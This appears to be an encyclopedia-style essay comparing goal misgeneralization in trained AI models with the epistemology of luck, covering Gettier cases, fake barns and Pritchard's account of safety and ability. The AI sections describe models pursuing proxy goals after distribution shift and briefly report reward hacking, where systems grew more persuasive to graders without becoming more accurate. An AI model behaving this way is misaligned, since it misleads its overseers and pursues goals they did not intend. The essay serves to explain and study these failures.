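# Intervening and environmental luck when AI models behave well by pursuing proxy goals

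## Proxy goals and the difference between true belief and knowledge

In machine learning, a proxy goal is a goal that differs from the one a model's developers intended but leads to the same behaviour in some range of situations. A model that pursues a proxy goal can pass every test its developers set, as long as all the tests fall within that range. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have worked for decades on a similar problem. A person can hold a true belief for good reasons and still be right only by luck. Comparing the two problems requires some background on how training shapes a model's behaviour and why luck became a difficulty for the theory of knowledge.

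### How training leaves room for a proxy

Developers shape a modern AI model's behaviour through training rather than writing it out by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network (a web of simple connected units) billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may train it further on a chosen dataset or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The rewards can be based on human judgements or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. In deployment, developers put the system to its intended use. The stages overlap in practice, and developers keep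 updating a system after its release. Still, at any given time the model has received feedback on only a limited set of situations, and it may meet a far larger set in use.

Those two sets can differ systematically. Researchers call this distribution shift, where a "distribution" is the range of situations that occur and how often each one occurs. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), it is the mechanism behind the failures described below. A model may still behave well after a shift, but that depends on what it learned, which the feedback alone does not determine.

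*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains in general terms why good performance in training does not determine how a model will behave on new data. Training searches through a family of functions that turn inputs into outputs. In reinforcement learning, the inputs are the states or observations that a model has met, and the outputs are its actions. Two settings of the network's parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can yield functions $f_{\theta_1}$ and $f_{\theta_2}$ that both perform well on the training data but differ on later data. The training score gives no reason to prefer either. Which function the developers end up with depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that its design and training method favour, and on chance, such as the random values from which training starts.

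The same holds for goals. A reward shows that an action went well but not why, and a mark on a graded example has the same limitation. Any goal that would lead to the rewarded actions throughout training therefore fits the record as well as the intended goal, meaning whatever the developers want the model's behaviour to achieve. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. A proxy goal can also shape behaviour without fitting the record perfectly. In one case that Shah and colleagues describe, the training data contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, but the model's later behaviour still fell partway between the intended goal and the proxy. This was possible because pursuing the proxy had scored well enough in training.

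*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an everyday example from human evolution. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, yet people mostly care about other things, such as rich food. (Natural selection has no intentions, so the term "intended goal" fits only loosely here.) When rich food was scarce, an appetite for it helped people survive and reproduce. People with full refrigerators still have the appetite and are just as skilled at finding food, but the appetite largely no longer helps them reproduce.

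Appetite also illustrates why a proxy can be more likely to be learned than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier to learn, either because they rely on simpler features or because they are denser, meaning that feedback on them arrives more often. Appetite is a denser proxy for reproduction, since people eat several times a day but have children only a few times in their lives.

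They argue that a learned proxy can cause trouble later only if two conditions hold. The training environment must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but stop tracking it afterwards. Neither condition guarantees that the model learns the proxy. But both are easily met, since almost any real problem calls for varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Whether the model learns the proxy therefore depends mostly on the inductive biases, which are hard to infer from the reward.

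### Goal misgeneralization

A model misgeneralizes its goal when it stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues define this through behaviour, so the model need not represent a goal internally or desire anything. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with training it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well with no further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. The weak point of this definition is its account of capability, which Shah and colleagues call provisional.

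Langosco and colleagues put the emphasis elsewhere. They write $R$ for the intended objective, the reward that the developers used in training, and $R'$ for the behavioural objective, the different reward that the model appears to optimize. To give "appears to optimize" a precise sense, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the model did. One explanation treats the model as an agent with some objective:

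$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$$

$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ is the probability that something aiming at a given objective would have produced this trajectory, weighted by how plausible the objective was beforehand and summed over all candidate objectives. $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ is a similar sum over "devices", fixed patterns of behaviour that aim at nothing. A model undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories.

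The two definitions differ on cases where a model pursues the wrong goal in a new environment but could not have achieved the intended goal there anyway. Langosco and colleagues would count such cases. Shah and colleagues would call them capability failures, because their definition requires that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar definition that keeps what the two have in common. This leads to the problem of predicting how an agent will behave in new environments from how developers trained it.

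Capability misgeneralization is a different failure, in which the model loses competence and flounders, gets stuck or acts at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues for keeping the two failures apart by considering a system that plans with two components, one that predicts each action's outcome and one that scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions should reduce incompetence, but if the scoring component is systematically biased, they may make matters worse because the system plans more effectively toward the wrong end. Langosco and colleagues add that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong objective can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

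*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* cautions that in real settings a wrong goal may often lead to a failure of capability as well, so that an observer sees only the failure of capability. The review also reports that, as of 2023, nobody could show conclusively that the systems in the known examples had learned a goal that merely correlated with the intended one in training. Attributing a proxy goal to a model from its behaviour is an inference, and a different proxy, or no goal at all, might explain the behaviour equally well.

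A badly specified reward is a third way to go wrong, and the word "proxy" can cause confusion here. In research on reward hacking, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) sets it out, the "proxy" is the reward signal itself. The developers optimize $\hat{r}$ when the true reward is $r^*$, and the agent scores well on $\hat{r}$ but badly on $r^*$. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people grading them but no more accurate. The signal in that experiment rewarded the wrong thing, whereas in goal misgeneralization the signal can be faultless. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask how the developers' own reward would score the bad behaviour in the new situation. A high score suggests that the reward is flawed, and a low score suggests that the fault lies in the goal the model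 learned. From here on, "proxy" means a goal or cue that the model picked up, not the reward.

Goal misgeneralization can be observed only in a distinguishing situation, one in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour. Until then, perhaps for a very long time, the model does exactly what its developers want. Researchers have mostly studied the eventual failure. The earlier successes are harder to describe, because they are real but something about them seems accidental. Philosophers have long studied the same kind of success in beliefs that are true by accident.

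### True belief, justified belief and luck

The knowledge in question is propositional knowledge, knowing *that* something is so. Its best-known analysis is justified true belief (JTB). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) states it this way: a person S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. Truth is required because nobody can know what is false, and belief because nobody knows what they do not believe. Justification, through good evidence or sound reasoning, was supposed to separate knowledge from lucky guesses. Suppose William flips a coin and becomes sure, for no reason, that it will land tails. If it does, his belief was true, but he did not know, because he guessed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* recounts a similar example from Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which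 Socrates describes a jury that reaches the true verdict through a speaker's rhetorical skill or through hearsay, and so lacks knowledge.

Sources disagree about how many philosophers ever held the three-part analysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* presents it as the analysis epistemologists would routinely have offered before 1963. The Stanford entry calls that story a "convenient fiction", because the analysis was spelled out mainly by its critics. The counterexamples count against the analysis whichever account is right.

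Bertrand Russell gave an example of a true belief that falls short of knowledge. Hetherington (2018) retells it with a specific time in *Knowing What Knowing Is*. Someone walking past a wall clock sees that it reads 9:12 and believes that it is 9:12. They are right, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. The walker has decent grounds for the belief, having relied on clocks all their life with good results, yet few people would say that they know the time. If they had looked at the clock ten minutes later, they would have formed a false belief, and nothing in their experience would have revealed the error.

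Such cases had circulated for centuries. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, imagined people who seek water on a hot day, see a mirage, go to the spot and find water there under a rock. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963), a paper of under three pages, turned these scattered examples into a research problem. Gettier began with two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if a person is justified in believing one thing, deduces another from it and accepts the second on that basis, they are justified in believing the second too.

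In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. He deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and by the second assumption he is justified in believing this too.

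However, the president's assurance is wrong, and Smith himself will get the job. Smith also has ten coins in his own pocket, without realizing it. His conclusion that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket is therefore true, and he justifiably believes it. But he does not know it, because his evidence was about Jones's coins, while the belief is true because of his own coins, which he never counted.

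William's coin toss suggested that knowledge requires good reasons. Smith's case shows that good reasons are not enough, because he has them and his belief is still true by luck. *Gettier Problems* attributes this to two features that all such cases share. The justification is fallible, meaning it supports the belief without guaranteeing its truth, and some odd circumstance then makes the belief true anyway. A philosopher could block the cases by rejecting Gettier's first assumption and requiring justification that rules out error. But hardly any evidence about the world meets that standard, so people would know almost nothing about the world.

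A milder repair adds a fourth condition, that the person did not infer the belief from anything false. This deals with Smith, who reasoned from a falsehood about Jones, but it has trouble with another example in the Stanford entry. James sees what looks like a dog in a nearby field and believes that there is a dog in the field. He is looking at a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, but a real dog is hidden a few feet from the robot. James seems to have inferred nothing, yet his belief is true only by luck. Since a belief can be true by luck even without false premises, epistemologists had to ask what luck is and which kinds of it are incompatible with knowledge. No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance since.

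A model with a proxy goal resembles these cases in some respects. It behaves well, its record in training gave the developers good but fallible grounds to expect that it would, and the good behaviour depends on circumstances that they may never have noticed. But a stopped clock is right for only a minute or so, twice a day, whereas a proxy may lead to the right action a million times in a row, which hardly looks like a coincidence. Epistemologists have since distinguished luck that intervenes between a person's ability and the resulting success from luck in the surroundings where the ability operates. No published work appears to have applied this distinction to the goals of AI models. To be worth applying, it has to clarify in what sense a model's good behaviour is lucky when it comes from a proxy, and whether the kind of luck affects what happens next.

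## Thought experiments that separate the two kinds of luck

Duncan Pritchard drew the distinction between intervening and environmental luck by starting with luck in general. In *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, Pritchard (2015) explains what makes any event lucky and in what way knowledge excludes luck, then derives a condition on knowledge from the two explanations. Most epistemologists after Gettier instead proposed a condition on knowledge, tested it on examples and patched it when it failed. Because Pritchard's account of luck is general, much of it also applies to successes other than true belief, such as hitting a target.

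### Luck as success that could easily have failed

On Pritchard's account, an event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of close possible worlds where the relevant initial conditions are the same. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and it is close if it differs little from the actual world. A lottery win is lucky because the same ticket in the same fair draw would have lost if the balls had tumbled slightly differently. This morning's sunrise was not lucky, since the sun also rises in all the close worlds. Philosophers call this the modal account of luck, where "modal" means concerning possibility and necessity. *On luck and modality* calls the underlying idea modal fragility.

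An outcome can be fragile in this sense without being improbable. Losing a lottery is overwhelmingly likely, but it still counts as bad luck because only a few balls had to fall differently for the ticket to win. Pritchard compares this with losing a bet, at equally long odds, that he will win the next Olympic 100 metres. Losing that bet wouldn't count as bad luck, because much about the world would have to change for him to win. Luck also comes in degrees. Someone a sniper's bullet misses by inches is luckier than someone it misses by a yard, because less would have had to change for the bullet to hit.

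Pritchard once required that a lucky event also matter to someone, but he later dropped this requirement. Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-luck epistemology and pragmatic encroachment*, imagines two lottery winners, one who needs the money for a life-saving operation and one who is indifferent to it. The win feels luckier to the first winner, but it is equally lucky for both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers understand luck in believing truly as a lack of control, rather than accepting the modal account.

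Veritic luck is luck in getting something right. A person's belief is true by veritic luck if beliefs they form on the same basis, such as a look at an object or a piece of reasoning, are false in a wide class of close worlds. This is separate from luck in the facts themselves. Church, in *The Gettier Problem*, gives the example of Eli, who sees a car crash into a tree on a road where accidents hardly ever happen. Eli knows that the crash happened, even if it was a fluke.

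A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false on the same basis. Two examples in Pritchard's *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2012) show why "easily" needs care. Lottie has a lottery ticket and, after the draw but before hearing the result, concludes from the odds that she has lost. She is right, but she does not know that she has lost. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his building and a few minutes later believes that it is in the basement. He is also right, and intuitively he does know. Ernie's belief might count as unsafe if safety ruled out every error in every fairly close world, but Lottie's might count as safe if a small proportion of errors were allowed.

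In Pritchard's solution, safety allows no error in the closest worlds, more as worlds become more remote, and any amount in distant ones. Lottie is wrong in a very close world, because only a few balls need to fall differently. Ernie is wrong only in worlds further away, because something would have to go wrong with the chute. If a snag in the chute nearly caught the bag, his error becomes close too, and he no longer seems to know. Lottie could learn that she lost by reading the result in a reliable newspaper, even though a misprint is more probable than her ticket winning.

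Safety also depends on the other beliefs that the same basis could easily have produced. Suppose someone works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that produces random numbers, and it happens to show 156. The belief that 12 × 13 is 156 could not have been false, since it is a truth of arithmetic. But the calculator could easily have shown another number and led its user to a false belief, so the basis is unsafe.

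An older condition, called sensitivity, requires that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false, however much would have had to change to make it false. Ernie's belief is not sensitive, because if the bag had stuck on the third floor he would still have believed that it was in the basement. Pritchard prefers safety partly because errors in such distant worlds do not make Ernie's belief unsafe.

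### Sheep, barns and arrows

Pritchard's usual example of intervening luck comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A farmer looks across a field, in good light and at close range, sees what he takes to be a sheep, and believes there is a sheep in the field. He is looking at a large hairy dog, but a real sheep is hidden behind it. His belief is unsafe because the sheep could easily have wandered off, and he would then have looked at the same dog and formed the same belief, which would have been false.

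The farmer's success is not owed to his ability either. His eyesight is good and he used it, but he was looking at a dog, and his belief is true because of an animal he never saw. Church describes such cases as double luck: bad luck undermines the person's reasons, and good luck then makes the belief true for a different reason. The farmer's eyesight did produce his true belief, so he would meet a condition that required only a true belief produced by an ability. To tell the two kinds of luck apart, one has to ask whether the ability explains why the belief is true.

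The standard example of environmental luck, which is older than the term, comes from Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976). Henry is driving through the countryside and naming what he sees for his son. He points out a real barn in full view, and he has excellent eyesight and enough time to look. Unknown to him, he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. If a façade had stood in that spot, he would have taken it for a barn. Goldman suggests that most people would say Henry knows he is looking at a barn before they hear about the façades, and would be strongly inclined to take it back afterwards.

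The justified-true-belief analysis cannot explain the change, since Henry's belief is true and his evidence is the same with or without the façades. Goldman's own earlier theory, which requires the fact to cause the belief, cannot explain it either, because the barn causes Henry's belief in both cases. Goldman proposed that knowing something requires the ability to tell it apart from relevant alternatives. Even without façades nearby, the object Henry sees could have been a façade. The nearby façades make that possibility a relevant alternative, and Henry cannot rule it out from the road.

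Pritchard explains the case through safety. Henry bases his belief on how a barn looks from the road, and in many close worlds that basis leads him to a false belief. Yet nothing comes between his eyesight and the barn, and his belief is true because he sees a real barn and recognises it. Henry's belief therefore fails the safety condition, but its truth is due to his ability. The farmer's belief also fails the safety condition, and its truth is not due to his ability.

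Such cases can also arise in more ordinary settings than a countryside full of fake barns. Kelp (2011), in *In Defence of Virtue Epistemology*, describes Liz, who looks out of her kitchen window and recognises her colleague Tony walking past. She does not know that Tony has an identical twin, who is visiting the town for the first time and is just around the corner. If she had looked out a couple of minutes later, she would have seen the twin and taken him for Tony.

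*Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010) illustrates the same contrast in action with two versions of a story about Archie, a skilled archer who hits his target. In one version, a freak gust of wind blows his arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. Archie shot well, but he hit the target because the gusts cancelled out. In the other version, there is no wind. Archie picks a target, shoots and hits it, unaware that all the other targets on the range are protected by a forcefield that would have repelled his arrow. He could easily have failed in either version, but the hit is his achievement only in the version without wind. The protected targets correspond to the barn façades and the one he chose to the real barn.

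Whether the forcefields make Archie lucky depends on what one holds fixed across the close worlds. If his choice of target is held fixed, he hits it in nearly all of them, and there is hardly any luck involved. The hit is lucky only if he could easily have chosen a different target. The same question arises about which building Henry happened to look at. Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology*, avoids it with a later pair of cases in which a dog runs onto the range. If the dog grabs the arrow and puts it in the target, the archer's success is a matter of intervening luck. If the dog narrowly fails to catch the arrow, which then hits the target, the luck is environmental, and the shot could easily have failed even with the choice of target held fixed.

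Pritchard argues that Henry can still use his ability to spot barns in a district full of façades, against the objection that an ability is always an ability to succeed in certain surroundings. Abilities do depend on normal surroundings in a broad sense, and making a pianist play underwater would not be a fair test of hers. But if she plays in a dry room surrounded by water, she uses the same ability as ever, even if the walls could give way at any moment. Likewise, Henry uses his usual ability when he looks at a real barn, even though he could easily have been looking at a façade.

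Kelp disagrees about Henry because he thinks recognising a barn by sight involves telling it apart from the other kinds of object in the area, which Henry cannot do. The pianist example does not fully answer this objection, because telling barns from lookalikes may well be part of recognising a barn, while keeping water out of a room is not part of playing the piano. The archer is a clearer example of environmental luck than Henry, because no one thinks that hitting a target involves telling it apart from protected ones.

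### When the danger is only a possibility

Goldman asked whether Henry would still have to rule out façades if the only ones were in Sweden, or if a single façade had once existed there and was now gone. He did not settle the question. Pritchard considers a related version in which Henry's district has no façades but easily could have had them. Suppose a film company almost chose the district for its sets. Every barn Henry passes is real, but in many close worlds he mistakes a façade for a barn, so his belief is still unsafe. The luck is now purely modal, meaning that it lies entirely in what could have happened and not in anything around him. Pritchard concedes that people feel less inclined to deny Henry knowledge here than in the original case.

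Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh (2004) devised an example of this kind as an objection to safety. Someone pours a glass of water and drinks it, believing correctly that it is pure. A person who has just won the lottery is standing next to them. She very nearly lost, and if she had, she would have put a tasteless, odourless, colourless toxin into the glass. The drinker would then have had the same experience and formed the same belief, but the belief would have been false. Neta and Rohrbaugh think that the drinker knows the water is pure, and that knowledge therefore does not require safety. Pritchard accepts that the belief is unsafe and that the drinker's success in forming a true belief is as much their own as in any ordinary case, but he denies that the belief is knowledge.

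Pritchard describes a person on Earth and a duplicate on another planet to show that such luck does not affect ability. The two are identical down to the smallest particle, and they share the same history, current surroundings and normal surroundings. Each forms the same true belief on the same basis. The only difference is that on the other planet this basis could easily have led to a false belief, so only the belief on Earth is safe. It is hard to see how one of them could deserve more credit than the other, since nothing that actually happens to them differs.

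Pritchard retells an example of Kelp's that makes the same point with a clock. A demon wants Chris to believe that it is 8:22 when he comes downstairs, and will tamper with the clock if necessary. Chris happens to come down at exactly 8:22, so the demon leaves the working clock alone and Chris reads the right time. If Chris had been a few minutes late, he would still have believed that it was 8:22. In nearby worlds he would therefore make much the same errors as the walker in Russell's example, who reads a stopped clock. But Chris is right because he read a working clock, whereas the walker is right because the clock happened to stop at a suitable time. To tell which kind of luck is present, one therefore has to know how the actual success came about as well as which errors could easily have occurred.

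### Safe success without ability

Environmental luck affects successes that are due to ability but are not safe. A success can also be safe without being due to ability, as in Pritchard's example of a helpful demon. The demon wants all of someone's beliefs about some subject to be true, although the person would get them wrong if left alone. Each time the person forms a belief, the demon changes the facts to fit it. The beliefs could not easily have been false, so they are safe and involve no veritic luck, but the person's ability has nothing to do with their being true.

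Pritchard's 2012 paper gives a version of the example without supernatural powers. A man called Temp reads the temperature of a room from a thermometer that, unknown to him, is broken and fluctuates at random. A hidden helper adjusts the thermostat so that the room always matches the reading. Temp is always right, but only because the temperature follows his thermometer, whereas a working thermometer would follow the temperature. Pritchard describes this as the wrong direction of fit. No adjustment to the safety condition would remove the problem, because safety requires beliefs and facts to match across close worlds, and they can match whichever of them depends on the other.

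Pritchard borrows a case with no helper, in which Alvin's brain lesion causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. The belief is bound to be true when he forms it this way, but it results from a malfunction rather than an ability.

Pritchard makes safety and ability separate conditions for knowledge because each can be present without the other. On his account, a person knows something if and only if they have a safe true belief that is the product of their relevant cognitive abilities, so that the safe success is to a significant degree to their credit. He deliberately says "to a significant degree" rather than the stronger "mainly". For example, suppose Jenny arrives in an unfamiliar city, asks the first person she meets for directions and believes the answer. Most of the credit belongs to her informant, but she contributes enough to know the way, because she would not have relied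 on an obvious tourist or followed absurd directions.

Pritchard uses another demon to explain why the definition gives credit for *safe* success, not just success. The demon wants Chris to form a true belief about the time. Chris's clock will work only if his lottery ticket has won. Otherwise it will show a plausible but wrong time, which the demon is ready to correct. The ticket wins, so the clock works and the demon does nothing. Chris is right because he can read a clock, but his belief is safe because the demon was ready to step in. According to Pritchard, Chris still does not know the time, since his ability explains why he is right but not why he could not easily have been wrong.

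Below, "arranged success" means a success that is safe because someone fixed the circumstances, not because of the agent's ability. Temp's success is arranged, and so is Chris's in the lottery ticket example. Alvin's is not, because no one planned his lesion.

An arranged success can be useful to other people. Pritchard describes a man who wrongly believes he is clairvoyant. His powerful wife wants him to keep believing it, so she fixes horse races to make his predictions come true. Anyone who knows about the wife can rely on his tips, but the tips would be worthless if she stopped fixing races.

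Pritchard uses this case to explain why the concept of knowledge has two conditions. He draws on the philosopher Edward Craig's suggestion that people came to need the concept to pick out good informants. A good informant could be someone with a reliable ability or someone whose word other people can rely on, and usually the same person is both. An insider can rely on the supposed clairvoyant's predictions even though he has no such ability. Henry has good eyesight, but a traveller who knew about the façades would be unwise to rely on him about barns. In Pritchard's view, the concept of knowledge came to require both.

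### Luck that does no harm

Some kinds of luck don't prevent knowledge. Pritchard takes an example from the philosopher Peter Unger, in which someone happens to pass a door while people behind it are talking, and hears what they say. A moment earlier or later, the passer-by would have been out of earshot. Pritchard calls this luck in getting evidence evidential luck. But the passer-by heard the words clearly, and so could hardly have been wrong about what the speakers said. The belief is safe and due to good hearing, so it meets both conditions. Luck in having an ability doesn't prevent knowledge either. In an example of Pritchard's that Church recounts, a man walking through a forest narrowly avoids a branch that would have blinded him. He is lucky that he can still see, but he knows what he sees afterwards.

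Coming close to forming no belief is also harmless. Someone may clearly remember when the Battle of Hastings took place, yet be so prone to self-doubt that they could easily have formed no belief about the date. Read strictly, the modal account makes their true belief lucky, because they do not form it in many close worlds. Pritchard dealt with this by shifting from luck to risk. Assessing a risk requires first naming the bad event, and for knowledge that event is a false belief, so forming no belief does not count. He adds that judgements of luck look back on how something turned out, while judgements of risk look ahead to what might go wrong.

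The line between harmless evidential luck and environmental luck depends on how one describes the basis of a belief. Pritchard acknowledges that the water case can be read either way. If the basis is the experience of seeming to drink water, the belief is unsafe, because it could easily have been false on that basis: a poisoned glass would have produced the same experience. If the basis is drinking pure water, the drinker was lucky to have that basis but could not have gone wrong on it.

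## Arguments and surveys on whether each kind of luck counts against a success

Hardly anyone thinks the farmer who mistook a dog for a sheep knows there is a sheep in the field. Whether Henry knows he is looking at a barn is far more disputed. Some philosophers hold that he does, and that the façades nearby leave him open to error without making his present belief any worse. If they are right, environmental luck concerns what might have happened and is not a defect in the success itself. Ethics has a parallel dispute about when a person who does the right thing deserves credit for it.

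### Why so much depends on the barn

Pritchard needs both safety and ability as conditions for knowledge only if neither guarantees the other. Carter, in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, calls this the independence thesis. It is uncontroversial that safety does not guarantee ability, since Temp's beliefs about the temperature are safe but owe nothing to his ability. The claim that ability does not guarantee safety rests on cases like Henry's, in which he must be right because of his ability and still lack knowledge. A critic can therefore argue either that Henry does know or that he is not right because of his ability.

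Pritchard thinks environmental luck spoils only some kinds of success. He still counts the archer's hit as an achievement, and he says something similar about understanding. *Epistemic luck in Goldman cases* (Murata, 2024) recounts his example. A man finds his house on fire, asks someone in a fire officer's uniform what caused it, and hears that it was faulty wiring. In one version, the informant is a partygoer in costume who happens to be right, and the man neither knows nor understands why his house is burning. In the other, the informant is a real officer, but the street is full of partygoers in the same costume who would have given a wrong answer. Here Pritchard thinks the man understands why his house is burning but does not know why. On this view, environmental luck damages knowledge in particular, because knowledge excludes luck in being right.

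Pritchard admits that people deny Henry knowledge less firmly than they deny it in Gettier's cases. He thinks this is because Henry's ability contributes much more to his being right than Smith's does, which makes people somewhat inclined to call the result knowledge. The explanation is plausible, but anyone who thinks Henry does know can explain the hesitation just as easily. Murata grants that there is something regrettable about Henry's position, because he is easy to fool, but denies that this deprives him of knowledge.

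### Whether ability is enough

Robust virtue epistemologists, including Ernest Sosa, John Greco and Linda Zagzebski, hold that a person knows something if and only if their being right is primarily creditable to their cognitive abilities. On this view, Henry seems to know he is looking at a barn, since he is right because he saw a barn and recognised it.

Sosa accepts this in part. He separates animal knowledge, which requires only that competence make the belief correct, from reflective knowledge, which also requires a competent grasp that the belief is correct because of competence. Someone in deceptive surroundings can have animal knowledge without reflective knowledge. Carter reports that Greco and Zagzebski deny that environmental luck is compatible with knowledge at all. They therefore have to explain how Henry can lack knowledge when his eyesight did so much to make him right.

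Carter tries to supply the explanation by distinguishing two things that one might credit to Henry: that he has a true belief, and that the belief he has is true. Luck in having a true belief is often harmless. Carter imagines Emma, a student who learns an obscure fact about Napoleon only because a computer glitch put her in the right professor's class. She was lucky to acquire the belief, but given how she acquired it, its truth was no accident. Carter argues that if only luck in the belief's being true prevents knowledge, then ability should have to explain why the belief is true, rather than why the person has a true belief.

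Carter proposes a test to show that Henry's ability does not explain this. The test holds fixed everything that a person's abilities contributed to an attempt. If the attempt still fails in most nearby worlds, its success is not primarily creditable to those abilities. His example is Phil, a skilled golfer who holes a shot from 300 yards. Skill explains why the ball went straight towards the pin at about the right distance, but even an excellent shot from there nearly always finishes near the hole and not in it. Carter thinks the archer and Henry are in the same position. With the same skill, the archer would mostly have hit protected targets, and Henry would mostly have looked at façades. If he is right, they fail the ability condition as well as the safety condition, and Pritchard loses his example of ability without safety.

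The golf shot is a doubtful guide to the other two cases. Wind and bounce steered Phil's ball into the hole, whereas the forcefields never touched the archer's arrow. Carter's test treats the two alike because it measures only how often the attempt succeeds across nearby worlds, which is close to asking whether the success was safe. A defender of Pritchard can reply that Carter has made safety part of the meaning of "creditable". Awkwardly, Carter would also have to credit one of Pritchard's duplicates on two planets and not the other, because of errors that neither of them made. He does show that "success because of ability" can mean two things, since Henry's eyesight explains how he came to have a true belief but not why he avoided the façades.

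### Whether Henry was lucky at all

Murata, who finds it natural to say that Henry knows, disputes the claim that Henry's belief could easily have been false. Whether it could have been depends on what counts as forming a belief on the same basis, and Murata argues that Pritchard has no consistent way to decide that.

His argument uses a detective story by the philosopher Paulina Sliwa. A detective is about to close a murder case in which everything at the scene points to a jilted lover with a record of assault. As she leaves, a large spider catches her eye by crawling over a tiny clue that she has repeatedly overlooked. She works out from the clue that the lover is innocent and arrests the real murderer. Sliwa and Murata both think that she knows who did it, and Pritchard allows that a detective can gain knowledge from evidence found by good fortune. But in many close worlds the spider takes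 another path and she arrests the wrong man. Her belief counts as safe only if we treat the clue as part of its basis and ignore the worlds in which she never notices it.

Murata then treats a version of the barn case the same way. A boy sees a real goat in a square where, unknown to him, there are also lifelike goat statues. If the detective's clue is part of the basis of her belief, the boy's sight of this goat should be part of the basis of his. With that held fixed, he could hardly have been wrong, and his luck is harmless luck in what he happened to see. Relaxing the requirement to include worlds in which the boy sees something similar would mean having to say how similar two pieces of evidence must be, and why the detective's misleading evidence is not similar enough to count against her. Murata sees no principled answer and concludes that it is simplest to accept that both of them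 know.

Pritchard could reply that the detective can tell whether she has the clue, and would have reached a different conclusion without it. The boy would have reached the same conclusion about a goat or a statue, because he cannot tell them apart. If two bases count as the same whenever the person could not tell them apart, the detective's belief is safe and the boy's is not. But the reply works only if bases are sorted by how things seem to the person, and people who think that Henry knows are likely to reject that. They can say that seeing a goat and seeing a statue are different ways of forming a belief, however alike they seem.

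Even on Murata's narrow reading, the farmer's belief remains lucky, because the sheep might not have been in the field even if we hold fixed that he saw this very dog. So at least one way of describing the basis of a belief removes the luck from Henry's case but not from the farmer's, and no equally natural description does the reverse. Intervening luck is the sturdier of the two notions because it depends less on how finely one describes what the person did.

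Small additions to the barn story can also change the verdict, as Tamar Gendler and John Hawthorne argued in 2005. Van Riel (2016) gives an example in *Real Knowledge Undermining Luck*. Like Henry, Simon drives through a district of façades and sees its one real barn. But before the trip, a friend who had examined that barn told him there was either a barn or a church at a certain crossing, without mentioning the façades. Simon reaches the crossing, sees the barn and believes it is a barn only because it looks like one. Van Riel thinks Simon knows it is a barn, even though he never uses what his friend told him and could just as easily have been looking at a façade elsewhere.

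If Simon had combined the friend's report with what he saw, Pritchard could agree that he knows, because a façade at that crossing would have made her report false. But the report seems to help even when Simon doesn't use it. Van Riel concludes that one should measure luck against everything that supports a belief, not just the method that produced it. He presents the central verdict as his own intuition, so a reader who does not share it has little reason to accept the conclusion. Still, Simon's eyes, the barn and the façades are the same in both versions, so a theory based only on those cannot explain why the verdict changes for those who think it does.

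### What people say when asked

Goldman expected most people to withdraw the claim that Henry knows once they heard about the façades. Philosophers relied on that expectation for decades before anyone tested it on the public. *Epistemic intuitions in fake-barn thought experiments* (Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2014) found that lay people mostly still attribute knowledge in fake-barn cases, though less readily than in ordinary cases. Older participants were less inclined to attribute knowledge in fake-barn cases than younger ones.

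The result weakens Pritchard's argument to the extent that the argument relies on what people ordinarily say. Environmental luck still made some difference, since the façades made people less willing to call the belief knowledge. This fits both Pritchard's remark that the intuition is weak and Murata's view that Henry knows but is badly placed, so the survey doesn't support one over the other.

Colaço and colleagues also varied the number of fakes, and participants were no less inclined to attribute knowledge when there were more of them. This finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that people are judging safety. Someone identifying buildings is more likely to make a mistake in a district with many façades than in one with a few, so if participants had been estimating that risk, more fakes should have lowered their ratings. Participants may instead have been judging whether the protagonist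 saw a barn and recognised it, which does not depend on the number of fakes.

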